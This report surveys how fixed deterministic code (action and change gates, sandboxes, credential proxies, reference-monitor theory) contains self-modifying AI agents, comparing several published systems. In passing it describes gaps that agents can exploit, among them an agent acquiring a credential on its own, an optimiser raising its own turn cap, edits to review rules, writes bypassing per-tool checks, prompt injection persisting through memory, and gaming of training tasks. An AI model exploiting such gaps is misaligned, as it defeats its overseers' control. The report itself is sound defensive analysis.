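# Fixed deterministic code as a containment layer around self-modifying AI agents

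## Agents that change themselves and the code that surrounds them

A self-modifying AI agent is one that can change something that shapes its own later behaviour, such as its instructions, memory, tools, program code or model weights. One way to contain such an agent is to run it inside ordinary deterministic code that it cannot change. This code, the fixed layer, controls which of the agent's actions reach the outside world and which changes to the agent take effect. The idea comes from operating systems, which for decades have kept untrusted programs from accessing files and devices directly by routing their requests through code that those programs cannot alter.

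### The model and the harness

A language model on its own only produces text. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, describe it as a function from a sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) to a probability distribution over the next token, with no side effects and no lasting state. It becomes an agent when engineers add a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs its actions. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as "a model plus a harness". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses nearly the same definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools.

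Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The harness assembles the model's input from standing instructions, the user's request, the session history and a description of each available tool. The model responds with structured text that names a tool, such as the one for writing files, and supplies its arguments, in this case a file path and the new contents. Nothing outside the model has changed yet. The harness parses the text into a call. If the system has an action gate, a check that allows, blocks or replaces a proposed action before it takes effect, the gate runs now. If the call passes, the host computer executes it, by default with all the rights of the user's account, and the file changes. The harness then appends the result to the history as text and runs the model again. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues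 (2026) centre their review of agent security on the moment when a tool is called, and argue that a system should authorise each action when it happens instead of relying on a broad credential that the agent received at the start.

The loop is vulnerable where results come back, because they enter the same input as the user's instructions and the model cannot reliably tell the two apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in material that the agent will read as data, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

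### What an agent can change about itself

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes self-evolving agents from static ones by which of their internal states they can rewrite based on their own experience, though both may have the same components. Six kinds of change are relevant to this report.

- Weights, the numerical parameters of the model. An agent writes practice problems, solves them, and trains its model further on the solutions that worked.
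- Prompts. An agent adds a line to its standing instructions telling it to run the tests before it finishes.
- Memory. An agent notes where a project keeps its configuration, and the harness loads the note in the next session.
- Tools. An agent writes a small program for converting spreadsheets and keeps it for later use. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, built up a library of skills in this way.
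- Harness code. A coding agent rewrites the routine that shortens its own session history.
- Choice of model. An agent redirects its requests from one company's model to another's.

Agents commonly change their own memory and tools in 2026. Li and colleagues examined five widely used agents and found persistent memory and installable packages of skills in all five. They ran three of them, the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In each, text that the agent wrote to a memory file reappeared in the model's input at the next session, so a note can work as an instruction. A prompt injection can also outlast its session if the agent stores the planted text. In a permissive mode, all three agents could also write to their own settings files, though the researchers did not test whether the new settings took effect.

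Rewriting harness code is mainly a research practice, but an active one. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, a paper from Google, map more than a dozen systems that do it. Some use the agent's own model to write the edits, and others use a separate model. The paper *SIA* describes this work as largely separate from research on agents that update their weights, and observes that harness edits tend to improve housekeeping, such as parsing and retries, more than reasoning about the task. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists four main directions of self-change: weights, memory, tools and workflow. It does not list choice of model, but Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, put a switch of model in the same class as an edited instruction, because either one changes what selects the agent's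 next action.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concluded that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. They found no study that establishes unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement.

### The parts of a fixed layer

A state machine lists the situations a run can be in and the permitted moves between them. For example, a coding agent might have to move from "editing" to "tests passed" before it can move to "deploying". The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tracks state in a similar way. When the agent issues a tool call t in state s, the monitor holds the call and computes the state that would follow, s′ = Δ(s, t), where Δ is the transition function. If the policy (the written rules that a gate applies) rejects s′, the monitor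 blocks the call, stays in s and returns an error message that the agent can act on. Otherwise the call runs and s′ becomes the current state.

A permission check compares a call, or the tool behind it, with a list of rules. A simple example from *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) is a rule that denies any tool that can both run shell commands and reach the network.

A validator checks finished work and accepts it only if it meets stated conditions. Shah and Kathrotia tested one that ran whenever a coding agent tried to end a task. The agent could stop only if it had changed some code, the edited files compiled, and a test run after the edits succeeded. For comparison, they gave the agent a written rule against finishing with an empty or untested change. On 20 tasks from a code repository not used for tuning, the agent stopped without verified work 3 times with no rule, 6 times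 with the written rule, and never with the version that enforced the conditions in code. The sample is small and the last version had other improvements too, but the written rule was clearly not an adequate substitute for enforcement in code.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, network, processes and resources a program can access. It acts below the level of tool calls, so its limits hold even if no gate checked the call that started the program.

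A spending limit caps turns, running time, money or tokens. If the limit is in code that a model can edit, it is only a default setting, because the model can raise it. Shah and Kathrotia's starting harness ended each run after 12 turns. When a second model, acting as optimiser, was allowed to rewrite the whole harness, it raised the cap to 28, and average use rose from about 115,000 tokens per task to about 452,000.

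A stop command ends a run from outside. It has to reach the running process and whatever that process has started, which is difficult. Li and colleagues found that one product's tool for stopping background tasks reported success while the process kept running, and that another product had no such tool.

### Deterministic does not mean correct

A gate is deterministic if the same input and stored state always give the same verdict. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats each policy as a deterministic function of four inputs: the agent's registered details, its steps so far, its proposed action, and a record of relevant facts shared by all agents in the organisation. The paper argues that audits need determinism, because nobody could check a log against the rules if the same sequence of steps could produce different verdicts. Two runs of the same task may still end in different verdicts,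 but only because the model took different steps.

None of this makes the verdict right, since, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, the guarantees of existing policy languages hold only if the policy supplied is correct. Ravindran and Deochake tested their rules on 16 tools, eight of them malicious. The best configuration classified 88 per cent correctly, with an F1 score for denials (a measure that counts both missed and mistaken denials) of 0.86. With so few tools, only one outcome fits both figures, in which the rules denied six malicious tools, admitted two and blocked no benign ones. Given the same evidence, the rules would admit the same two every time. Adding an analysis of the tools' source code exposed more risky behaviour, but it also led the rules to block more things that the policy's writers would have wanted to allow.

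Shah and Kathrotia's validator had a similar flaw. With a stronger model, it accepted one unverified finish because its code was written to waive the check on the last permitted turn.

A system labeled deterministic may also be deterministic only in its later steps. In *VEPA* (2026), a system that enforces formal policies on agents, a language model first converts raw text into a typed event, and fixed rules then apply to that event. The same event always gets the same verdict under the same policy, but the rules cannot correct an event that the language model got wrong.

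### The reference monitor

The classic test for code of this kind is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the work of a US Air Force panel on computers whose users held different security clearances. The threat was a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run programs of his own, and a self-modifying agent is in much the same position. The panel favoured a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what it may do. Anderson set three requirements:

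- The mechanism must always be invoked, a condition also known as complete mediation.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

According to Anderson, the operating system GCOS III failed all of them. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when it was acting for a user. If the operating system was counted as part of the mechanism, the mechanism became far too large to verify, because the operating system and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. Test break-ins showed that the system was also open to tampering.

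Self-modification makes complete mediation harder to maintain because a gate covers only the paths its designers knew about, and an agent that adds a tool may add a path. Writes can bypass a check even without new tools. Li and colleagues found that the three products they tested attached their file checks to individual tools and not to the whole process, so a write blocked in one tool could still go through another. An agent may also change a tool's code but keep its name. Zhang and Zhang state the condition that must still hold after such a change as Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a): the effects of action a in state S must lie within the effects that the monitor treats it as requesting. If an agent rewrites its "run tests" tool so that it also uploads the results, the gate still runs on every call but relies on a description of the tool that is no longer accurate.

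The gate is no longer tamper-proof once the agent can edit its rules, settings or logs. Shah and Kathrotia argue that an editable harness must never control its own permission boundaries, grading or audit logs. Rules in the prompt are the clearest violation of this principle. In an audit of common defences, Li and colleagues judge that such rules meet none of Anderson's requirements, because the model might not follow them, injected text can override them, and their effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can verify. Developers seem to be drawing a similar conclusion, as *Harness Engineering* records rules of behaviour moving from prompts into configuration between April and July 2026.

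The trusted base, meaning all the software, hardware and people that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, has to be small. Engineers can verify a fixed layer once, but if that layer relies on code the agent can edit, such as a parser, each edit invalidates the verification. Anderson treated any program that runs with the check suspended as part of the security apparatus and held it to the same requirements. Production harnesses run to tens of thousands of lines, so a design that trusts the whole harness has too large a trusted base even before the agent changes anything.

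### Gating actions and gating changes

An action gate checks a specific proposed action and its arguments just before the action would take effect. It suits safety properties, which are rules whose every violation can be identified at a specific step of a run. A change gate decides whether a proposed self-change becomes part of the running agent. This is harder because a new instruction or set of weights does nothing by itself and matters only through the later actions it will influence.

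In practice, change gates rely on tests. Shah and Kathrotia's gate tested edits to four modules of a harness, one at a time, and accepted three. It rejected a rise in the turn cap from 12 to 18, which had improved results on the development tasks but lowered them on a separate validation set and exceeded a limit of 110,000 tokens. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a gate on an agent's instructions. The agent may draft new rules, but a rule becomes permanent only after validation against recorded cases, and the agent cannot edit the evaluator, the gate, the cases or the record of accepted changes. The paper acknowledges that this design assumes the agent is not trying to get round the gate, and that damage to any behaviour the recorded cases do not exercise goes undetected.

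Experiments on gates that check actions and gates that check revisions therefore measure different things. An experiment that counts blocked calls measures how well a gate stops actions. Its result applies to a changed agent only if every call still passes through the gate, the gate still receives accurate information about each call, and the mix of calls is similar. An experiment in which a gate keeps out harmful revisions measures how well test cases predict the agent's later work, and that prediction is reliable only to the extent that the test cases resemble that work.

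Zhang and Zhang propose that when a user grants authority to an agent, the grant should fix both a list of the kinds of self-change that leave it in force and a ceiling B on the effects it can ever permit. A change outside the list suspends the grant, even if the agent's next request is trivial. Below the ceiling, the agent's active authority may shrink freely and may grow on specified evidence, but the monitor always limits it to P = P_proposed ∩ B, and only the user can issue a new B. They prove that no self-change can extend protected effects beyond what the user allowed, provided that mediation is complete, the monitor lies outside the agent's control, delegated authority stays under the same ceiling, and Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) holds for every action. The proof does not require anyone to understand how the agent has changed, but it also does not show whether the agent still serves the user's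 purpose. An agent that has changed for the worse keeps whatever authority remains active below the ceiling until a change outside the list suspends the grant.

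## How published systems separate fixed code from editable code

Anyone who builds a self-modifying agent has to decide which files the agent may rewrite. Making too few files editable limits how much the agent can improve, while making too many editable lets it change its own grades or permissions. The published descriptions of two systems from 2026 are detailed enough to trace a single self-change through each. Infinity Machine, a research agent, has a change gate that compares files and test scores. Ouroboros, a coding agent, relies largely on language models to review its changes.

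### A gate built from file checks and test scores

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an agent for problems whose answers can be checked by a program or against data, such as finding a smaller circuit for a given task. A language model works on the problem in a fresh sandbox for up to about an hour, writes its own search code, and submits a solution with a lab notebook.

The editable part contains prompts, tools, skills and a playbook, which is a list of short lessons, each with an identifier, its supporting runs and a confidence level. It also contains the instructions of the meta agent, a second model that proposes changes to the system, so the improvement procedure can also be improved. The fixed layer contains the scorers, the hidden tests, the archive of earlier versions, the change gate, the spending controls and the code that assigns search strategies. Ganesan's rule lets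 the agent edit anything it could have a legitimate reason to change, except what would let it change its own grade.

The fixed layer also records tool calls itself and scores each solution in a separate sandbox, instead of using the agent's account of its work. Agents see a public score, while a private score comes from data that no agent's sandbox contains. When a task has an exact checker, no data needs to be hidden, so the fixed layer produces the private score by running the same checker again.

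A self-change usually starts with the meta agent, which reads records of recent runs, looks for weaknesses and drafts one edit. It attaches a statement of the evidence, the suspected cause and the tasks on which it expects better results. The fixed layer later compares these predictions with the scores, and calls less often on a meta agent whose predictions keep failing. The edit then has to satisfy three rules about files:

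- It may change only files in the editable part.
- Every file in the fixed layer must stay identical, byte for byte.
- It may change at most 12 files.

The second rule backs up the first by comparing the contents of the files, so it would also catch a change that a list of changed paths had missed.

An edit that satisfies these rules is then tested for performance against the incumbent, the version currently in use. The test has three held-in tasks, which the improvement process can use (parsing a data file, planning a short tour and colouring a graph), and two held-out tasks, which check whether a gain carries over (merging intervals and packing bins). The gate accepts the edit only if neither set's score falls more than 0.03 below the incumbent's and the cost is at most 1.5 times the incumbent's. If the gain is larger than 0.3, the edit waits for a person to review it, presumably because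 a jump that large is more likely to come from a fault in the test than from a better agent.

The gate has graded one self-change. It came from consolidation, a separate process that turns run records into playbook entries, which must pass the same gate. A bug in the fixed layer had kept the records of the first 16 runs out of the system's memory. After Ganesan repaired the bug, consolidation drew four lessons from those records. One was to list the approaches already tried, as recorded in earlier notes, and pick a new one. Another was to test a restricted family of solutions for about a minute before spending the whole budget on it.

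The version with the four lessons scored 0.944 on the held-in tasks, against 0.927 for the incumbent, and both scored 1.000 on the held-out tasks. The incumbent cost $2.72 to run, which set the limit at $4.08. The new version cost $5.50, or 2.02 times as much as the incumbent, so the gate rejected it. The lessons had made the agent run more experiments, which caused both the small gain and the higher cost.

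The rule worked as written, but it relied on limited measurements. The gate ran each task once, and the gain of 0.017 was smaller than the 0.03 it treats as noise. The incumbent already had perfect scores on the held-out tasks, so those tasks could reveal harm but not improvement. The rule about gains above 0.3 could not have applied to either average, because both were already too close to the maximum score of 1 to rise that much. The lessons came from hard combinatorics problems, but the gate tested them on short programming exercises. The gate's arithmetic is deterministic, but the scores and costs it uses come from language-model runs, and a second grading might have produced different values.

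The gate also does not require an edit to improve anything, because Ganesan set the minimum gain to zero. It compares each edit with the current version, never with the original, so small losses on one set of tasks could add up over a series of accepted edits.

The design limits agents' actions more by confining them than by checking each call. Agents run in containers with a read-only system disk and, by default, no network access. The containers hold no credentials and no part of the fixed layer. The spending control checks the total before each model call, so a run can exceed its $4 cap by roughly the price of one call. Agents cannot publish anything, and Ganesan made every submission to outside sites himself.

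The agent cannot edit the fixed layer, but people can. Ganesan rewrote the lists of search strategies by hand three times, which he counts as changes to the fixed layer. He also wrote the harness and the scorers, which are part of the trusted base, with help from Claude, the model family the agents run on.

In the system's autonomous mode, agents also write the scorers. One agent chooses a problem and writes a scorer for it. The fixed layer runs that scorer on at least four examples with known answers. Another agent then tries to construct invalid solutions that the scorer would accept, and the fixed layer replays every attempt. If none succeeds, the scorer goes into use without human approval. After the search, a further agent, which never sees the scorer, checks the result with its own program. The procedure for approving a scorer stays fixed in this mode, but it once approved a scorer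 that ranked solutions in the wrong order.

### A gate that depends on reviewers

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) places a launcher and a supervisor outside the repository that the agent rewrites. The launcher starts the system, supervises its processes and handles emergency stops. The repository holds nearly everything else, including the agent's main loop, tools, prompts, memory handling and user interfaces. It also holds the review logic, which Infinity Machine keeps in its fixed layer.

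The owner chooses how far the agent may edit this repository:

- In light mode, it may not edit the repository at all.
- In advanced mode, it may edit ordinary files, but the files that govern its own behaviour and review are protected.
- In pro mode, it may edit the protected files too, provided that the edits pass review.

One adopted change comes from Hope, a copy of the agent that has run in public since February 2026. Its deep self-reviews of its own code kept aborting, apparently because the model was unavailable. Hope found that the code bundled for each review had grown too large for the model's input. It wrote a replacement that limits the bundle's size and prioritizes files that many others depend on.

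A change like this goes through a fixed sequence. Deterministic checks first examine the version number, the boundaries around data and the size of the code. The system then computes a fingerprint of the proposed change, a short value that identifies its exact content. A panel of language models reviews the change against the agent's constitution, a document of principles that is always part of the agent's input. If too few reviewers respond, the result cannot count as a pass. After the review, the system computes the fingerprint again and abandons the commit if it has changed. Otherwise, it commits the change, and the new code runs later tasks.

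The fingerprint prevents the system from adopting a different version from the one reviewers approved. Any write after a review invalidates that review. Helper agents that the main agent starts cannot commit to the live repository, so their work passes through the main agent and the same gate. These checks ensure that the adopted change is the one the panel saw, but they don't help the panel judge whether the change is good.

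That judgement comes from models, which may reach different verdicts on the same change. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers can miss the same problems as the agent. In the "max" context mode, an additional reviewer considers the whole repository, including how the change affects other code. The "low" mode skips this step. Infinity Machine tests how a changed version performs, whereas the Ouroboros panel mainly reads the change. Reading may reveal a dangerous edit that would leave test scores unchanged, but it gives less direct evidence of how the new version will behave.

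Pro mode weakens the separation further because the agent can propose a change to the review rules and the existing reviewers can approve it. Reviewers would then judge later changes by rules the agent had helped write. Zhang and Zhang's proof requires a monitor outside the agent's control, and the review gate no longer meets that requirement in this mode. Even the adopted repair had changed which code a review would contain. That repair affected self-reviews, not the panel that approves commits, but the repository contains the logic for both.

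Protection is firmer in advanced mode, but Razzhigaev and colleagues describe it as a guard against "ordinary write tools". Other tools may still get around it, since Li and colleagues found that a write blocked in one tool could go through another. The commit gate covers only the repository, and Razzhigaev and colleagues describe no comparable review for the agent's notes and memory, whereas Infinity Machine sends new playbook entries through its change gate.

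The controls outside the repository fit the definition of a fixed layer much better. The agent cannot raise its external spending cap with its ordinary tools. The operator has a private, authenticated channel for setting budgets, choosing the model and sending the stop command. The supervisor reads that command before the agent receives the message, then ends the agent's process and everything it has started, so a stop does not depend on the model's cooperation or on the condition of the code the agent has rewritten. The public can talk to Hope, but their messages cannot directly trigger a commit, a restart or a shell command.

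Ouroboros is therefore only partly fixed and partly deterministic. Its owner can reliably halt it and limit its spending, but how it changes between those interventions depends on the model's judgement and the mode the owner has selected.

### Archives that keep every working variant

Another group of systems hardly uses a change gate. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-improving coding agent from 2025, is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite helps. The newer system uses tests instead of proofs. According to *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026), it picks a parent from an archive of agents, lets the parent modify its own code, tests the resulting agent and adds it to the archive. The new agent has to be a valid program, but it does not have to outperform its parent.

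Fixed code controls which agents have descendants. In Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent with score α and n working children receives the weight

w = 1 / [(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × (1 + n)],

where m is the average score of the three best agents. The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to w. Suppose that m is 0.6. An agent that scores 0.6 and has no children has a weight of 0.5, while one that scores 0.3 has a weight of about 0.05. The weaker agent is thus about a tenth as likely to be chosen. After nine children, the stronger agent's weight also falls to 0.05 and the two have equal chances.

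This rule suits a search, because a poor agent may lead to a good one several generations later. It is weak containment, because it makes a bad self-change less influential but never excludes it. That weakness is tolerable in these systems because their agents work on benchmark tasks inside containers. In a deployed system with one running agent, an accepted change affects real work immediately.

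The systems differ in how much of the improvement process the agent can edit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed step written by the researchers turns a failed attempt into instructions about what the agent should improve. Hyperagents removes this step and puts the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the modifications in one editable program. The program can change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and how it calls the model. The evaluator, the task data, the model, the number of iterations and, in the main experiments, parent selection remain fixed.

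In a side experiment, the researchers also made parent selection editable, and the newest agent chose which agents would reproduce. Its selection rules scored slightly below the hand-written one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues regard the remaining fixed parts as both a safety measure and a limit on self-improvement. They say that future systems might modify the evaluation procedure, the execution environment and eventually the hardware.

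*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed code for a different purpose, to choose the evidence behind each edit. The agent may rewrite the software around its model but not the model's weights. When the search procedure selects an agent for modification, it gives the editing model one of three sets of records: a single failed attempt, two attempts by the same agent at different tasks, or attempts by two agents at the same task. It picks the set at random, with preset weights, from those the archive can supply. This procedure influences the edits but does not evaluate them, and Liu and colleagues point out that good evidence does not guarantee a correct or maintainable change.

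The boundary also covers access to test answers. The Darwin Gödel Machine withholds a benchmark's private tests from the agent while it works on a task. However, the fixed step that proposes improvements shows those tests to a language model and asks it for a plan that is not specific to any one problem. Keeping details of the tests out of the next agent therefore depends partly on the model following that prompt. Hyperagents uses its final test tasks only for evaluation and hides them from both the working and the modifying agent, but notes that this does not stop an agent from gaming the tasks it trains on.

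All three systems run agent-written code in isolation, but some are stricter than others. Mendel Gödel Machine runs both modification and evaluation in containers that have no network access and can read only the files the host shares with them. Liu and colleagues say this follows the protocol of earlier archive-based agents, the line of work that the Darwin Gödel Machine began. Hyperagents uses containers with a restricted workspace and limits on time, memory and computing power. Its network restriction is looser. The paper rules out "general external network access", but the agent's shell can still fetch common software packages from a mirror.

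Like Zhang and Zhang's ceiling, this isolation limits the effects of a change even if nobody has understood the change. The isolation depends on the container, however, and containers share the host machine's operating-system kernel, so the kernel is also part of the trusted base.

### Moving permissions out of the model

Liu and colleagues warn that anyone who gives a self-modifying agent access to production systems should first review its boundary again. Azure SRE Agent, a commercial service that investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems, has that kind of access. Microsoft describes its design in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026). The agent changes itself less than the research systems do. It writes and runs programs, and according to Microsoft's security documentation it also keeps memory files and summaries of past incidents between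 sessions.

Microsoft's first version put the harness, tools, credentials and model-written code on one machine. The company abandoned this layout after an early test in which the agent acquired a credential itself instead of waiting for the harness to supply one. It concluded that a check is unreliable if the agent can inspect or alter it.

The current version has four separate parts. The model's reasoning and the orchestration of its work run in a trusted environment. Tools and model-written code run in a small virtual machine, which has a stronger boundary than a container because it has its own operating-system kernel. A credential service and a network proxy run separately from both. Each tool call starts a new process in the virtual machine, and the system ends that process and all its descendant processes when the call finishes.

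Suppose the agent needs to send a code change to a repository. The ordinary version-control program requests a credential and receives a substitute that is useless by itself. The program then sends its request through the proxy, which checks that the substitute belongs to the current tool call and has not been used before, and that the request is going to the approved repository and is only for the approved operation. The proxy inserts a real, short-lived credential only if all these checks pass. The agent can therefore use its permissions without holding a password or key that it could copy, store in memory or send elsewhere.

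However the agent changes, its requests still have to pass through the same proxy, even if it has written a new tool or learned a bad habit from its memory. The proxy does not assess whether a permitted action is wise, so Microsoft's post also describes a simple rule under which the agent may read without approval, needs human approval to write and cannot delete. The company is working on a replacement that would score each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. This would let more actions proceed unattended, but it would depend on a judgement about risk, whereas the current rule only has to distinguish reads, writes and deletions.

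Azure SRE Agent controls changes to its shared memory mainly through user roles. Otherwise, a user with few rights could teach the agent something that affects an administrator's later session. The user's role determines which tools the agent receives, which memory it can read or write, and which credentials the proxy may insert. Ordinary users can talk to the agent but cannot change its shared behaviour. The environment may reduce a user's authority, but the agent can never extend it, which resembles the ceiling that Zhang and Zhang propose. However, Microsoft describes no performance test for new memories, so a harmful lesson from a user with the right role could persist.

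The strength of the boundary also depends on how customers configure it. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* says the customer chooses a read-only or privileged level when creating the agent. The post says that every change requires approval, but the security documentation also describes an autonomous mode in which the agent uses its own identity directly. The post also describes a network boundary that blocks outgoing connections by default, whereas Microsoft's network documentation lists "Unrestricted" as the default mode and recommends a private virtual network for production use. These texts may refer to different layers or versions of the service, but a customer who relied on the post alone could still end up with a looser boundary than expected.

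### What each system freezes

| System | Frozen | Editable by the agent | Who can change the frozen part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity Machine | Scorers, hidden tests, archive, change gate, strategy lists, budget | Prompts, tools, skills, playbook, improvement procedure | The operator |
| Ouroboros | Launcher, supervisor, stop command, spending cap; governing files in light and advanced modes | Main loop, tools, prompts, memory, interfaces; governing files in pro mode, after review | The owner, who also selects the mode |
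| Darwin Gödel Machine | Evaluator, choice of parents, step that writes improvement instructions | The coding agent's own code | The researchers |
| Hyperagents | Evaluator, task data, model, number of iterations, choice of parents | The code that does the tasks and the code that makes modifications | The researchers; in one side experiment, the agent could change the choice of parents |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Model weights, evaluation, search procedure, selection of evidence for edits | The software around the model | The researchers |
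| Azure SRE Agent | Credential service, network proxy, user roles, approval rules | Memory; files and programs inside its virtual machine | Microsoft; customers set permission level, run mode and network mode |

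## Which rules a check before each action can enforce

Microsoft's ban on deletions in Azure SRE Agent and Ganesan's spending cap in Infinity Machine must hold however the agent changes. Whether a rule can do so depends largely on its form. Around 2000, computer scientists worked out the main limits on enforcing rules for ordinary untrusted programs, and recent work extends their results to agents that send email and move money.

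### Traces, bad prefixes and safety properties

A trace is the sequence of actions in one run of a program, together with their data. A payment assistant's trace might begin with reading an invoice, transferring 300 to the supplier and emailing the user. A prefix is any opening stretch of a trace. In the theory, traces can be infinite, because nobody can say in advance when an agent will stop, and a policy is the set P of all traces that the rules permit.

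A bad prefix is a finite stretch that has already broken the policy beyond repair, so that no continuation can bring the trace back into P. A policy is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. In symbols, for every trace x outside P,

∃n ∀y: x≤n · y ∉ P,

where x≤n stands for the first n actions of x, and y for any continuation.

*Soteria* (2026), a system that enforces formal rules on language-model agents, includes a typical example: an agent may cancel a reservation only after looking it up. The bad prefix ends at the first cancellation without a prior lookup, and nothing the agent does afterwards can undo the breach. Some rules about an agent's changes to itself also have this form. For example, a single oversized edit breaks Infinity Machine's limit of 12 changed files per edit at an identifiable step.

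A rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed is a different kind of rule, called a liveness property, which any finite run can still go on to satisfy. An unconfirmed payment does not yet break the rule, because the confirmation may still come. A run in which the confirmation never comes does break it, but no finite part of that run proves the violation.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

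Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that follow a program step by step and end the run if the next step would violate the policy. Firewalls, reference monitors and most access checks in operating systems belong to this class. He proved that mechanisms in this class can enforce only safety properties.

The proof starts from the information such a monitor has, which is the steps of the current run so far. The monitor has no access to other runs, so whether a run satisfies the policy must depend on that run alone. The monitor also has no access to future steps, and the program might stop at any point, so it cannot allow a run to pass through a forbidden point even if later steps could make up for it. If the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

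One of Schneider's example rules forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this rule with a two-state machine. The machine starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. The second state doesn't allow sending, so the monitor ends the run if the program tries to send. However long the run, the monitor only needs to store whether the program has read a file.

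Several monitors of this kind running together enforce all their policies at once. A monitor for a strict policy also enforces every looser one. By that standard, even a monitor that permits nothing enforces almost any policy, so later definitions also require a monitor to leave compliant runs alone.

A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties. One example is a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a shared resource. Any run in which someone has waited too long is a bad prefix, but stopping the program does not prevent the violation, because time keeps passing. Stopping the program would work if the rule counted program steps instead of seconds. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, generalizes this observation into a theory that separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. An agent's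 gate can prevent an outgoing email, but not the passage of time or a user's decision to withdraw access.

### What a monitor gains by holding actions back

A monitor can do more than allow a step or end the run. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, described monitors that can also suppress individual actions and insert their own. They called a monitor with all these powers an edit automaton.

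Their example is a market in which anyone who takes apples must pay for them. When a program tries to take three apples, the monitor holds the action back but reports success to the program. If the program's next action is to pay for three apples, the monitor releases both actions together. If it does anything else, the monitor issues a warning and drops the held action. Outside observers therefore never see apples leave without payment. A monitor that can only stop the program must either block the first step, even in runs where payment would have followed, or allow it and risk that payment never comes.

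A monitor that can hold actions back and release them later can enforce more than safety properties. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, proved that such monitors, called edit automata, can enforce every reasonable renewal property. In a renewal property, an infinite trace complies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes comply. "Reasonable" means that a program can decide whether a finite trace complies, and that doing nothing complies. Transactions fit this pattern because a run may fail to comply partway through a transaction and comply again at the end. The rule that a program must eventually perform an audit if it does anything also fits. The monitor holds back every action until the audit arrives, so if no audit arrives, no action takes effect.

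Even an edit automaton cannot enforce every rule that requires something to happen eventually. Suppose a program must eventually close each resource it opens. A program that runs forever can obey this rule while always opening a new resource before closing the last one. At least one resource is then open at every moment after the start, so the actions so far never satisfy the rule, and the monitor would hold them back forever even though the full run is legal.

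A monitor can enforce more than safety properties only if it can let the program continue as though a withheld action had happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot do this with an email whose reply the program needs, because the reply will come only if the email is sent. In their earlier report, they also considered monitors that must pass each compliant action on before the next one arrives. They proved that under this condition, and with no prior restriction on what the program may attempt, suppressing and inserting actions adds nothing, and edit automata enforce exactly the safety properties. They consider this condition the right standard for programs that need a returned value before they can continue. Most tool-using agents work this way, since the harness puts the result of one call into the model's input before the model proposes another.

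The same limit applies to irreversible payments. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a rule that every payment must later be confirmed. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation comes. A gate that must decide at once fails either way, because blocking the payment disrupts an agent that would have confirmed it a moment later, and allowing it breaks the rule if no confirmation follows, when the money has already gone.

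Designers can often replace such a rule with a safety property that serves nearly the same purpose. For example, they can require the confirmation before the payment, or forbid any further action until the confirmation arrives. A gate can enforce either of these rules, though they are stricter or weaker than the original.

### The exact limit for a gate on an agent's actions

Ray's main example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three rules:

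- It must never email private personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient in a day must never exceed a cap.
- After the user withdraws access, it must send nothing more.

All three are safety properties. The cap and the withdrawal rule depend on facts that ordinary code can check, while the rule on private data also requires judging what a text contains.

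A gate in this model receives the history of actions that have taken effect, the proposed action and a fixed set of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the recipient is on the approved list. It allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. Ray calls a gate sound if the actions that take effect never form a bad prefix, whatever the stream of proposals. He calls it transparent if it never blocks or alters anything in a stream that already complies with the policy. A gate effectively enforces the policy if it is both sound and transparent.

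Theorem 1 states exactly when this is possible. For any policy P that permits at least one trace,

a deterministic gate effectively enforces P ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π].

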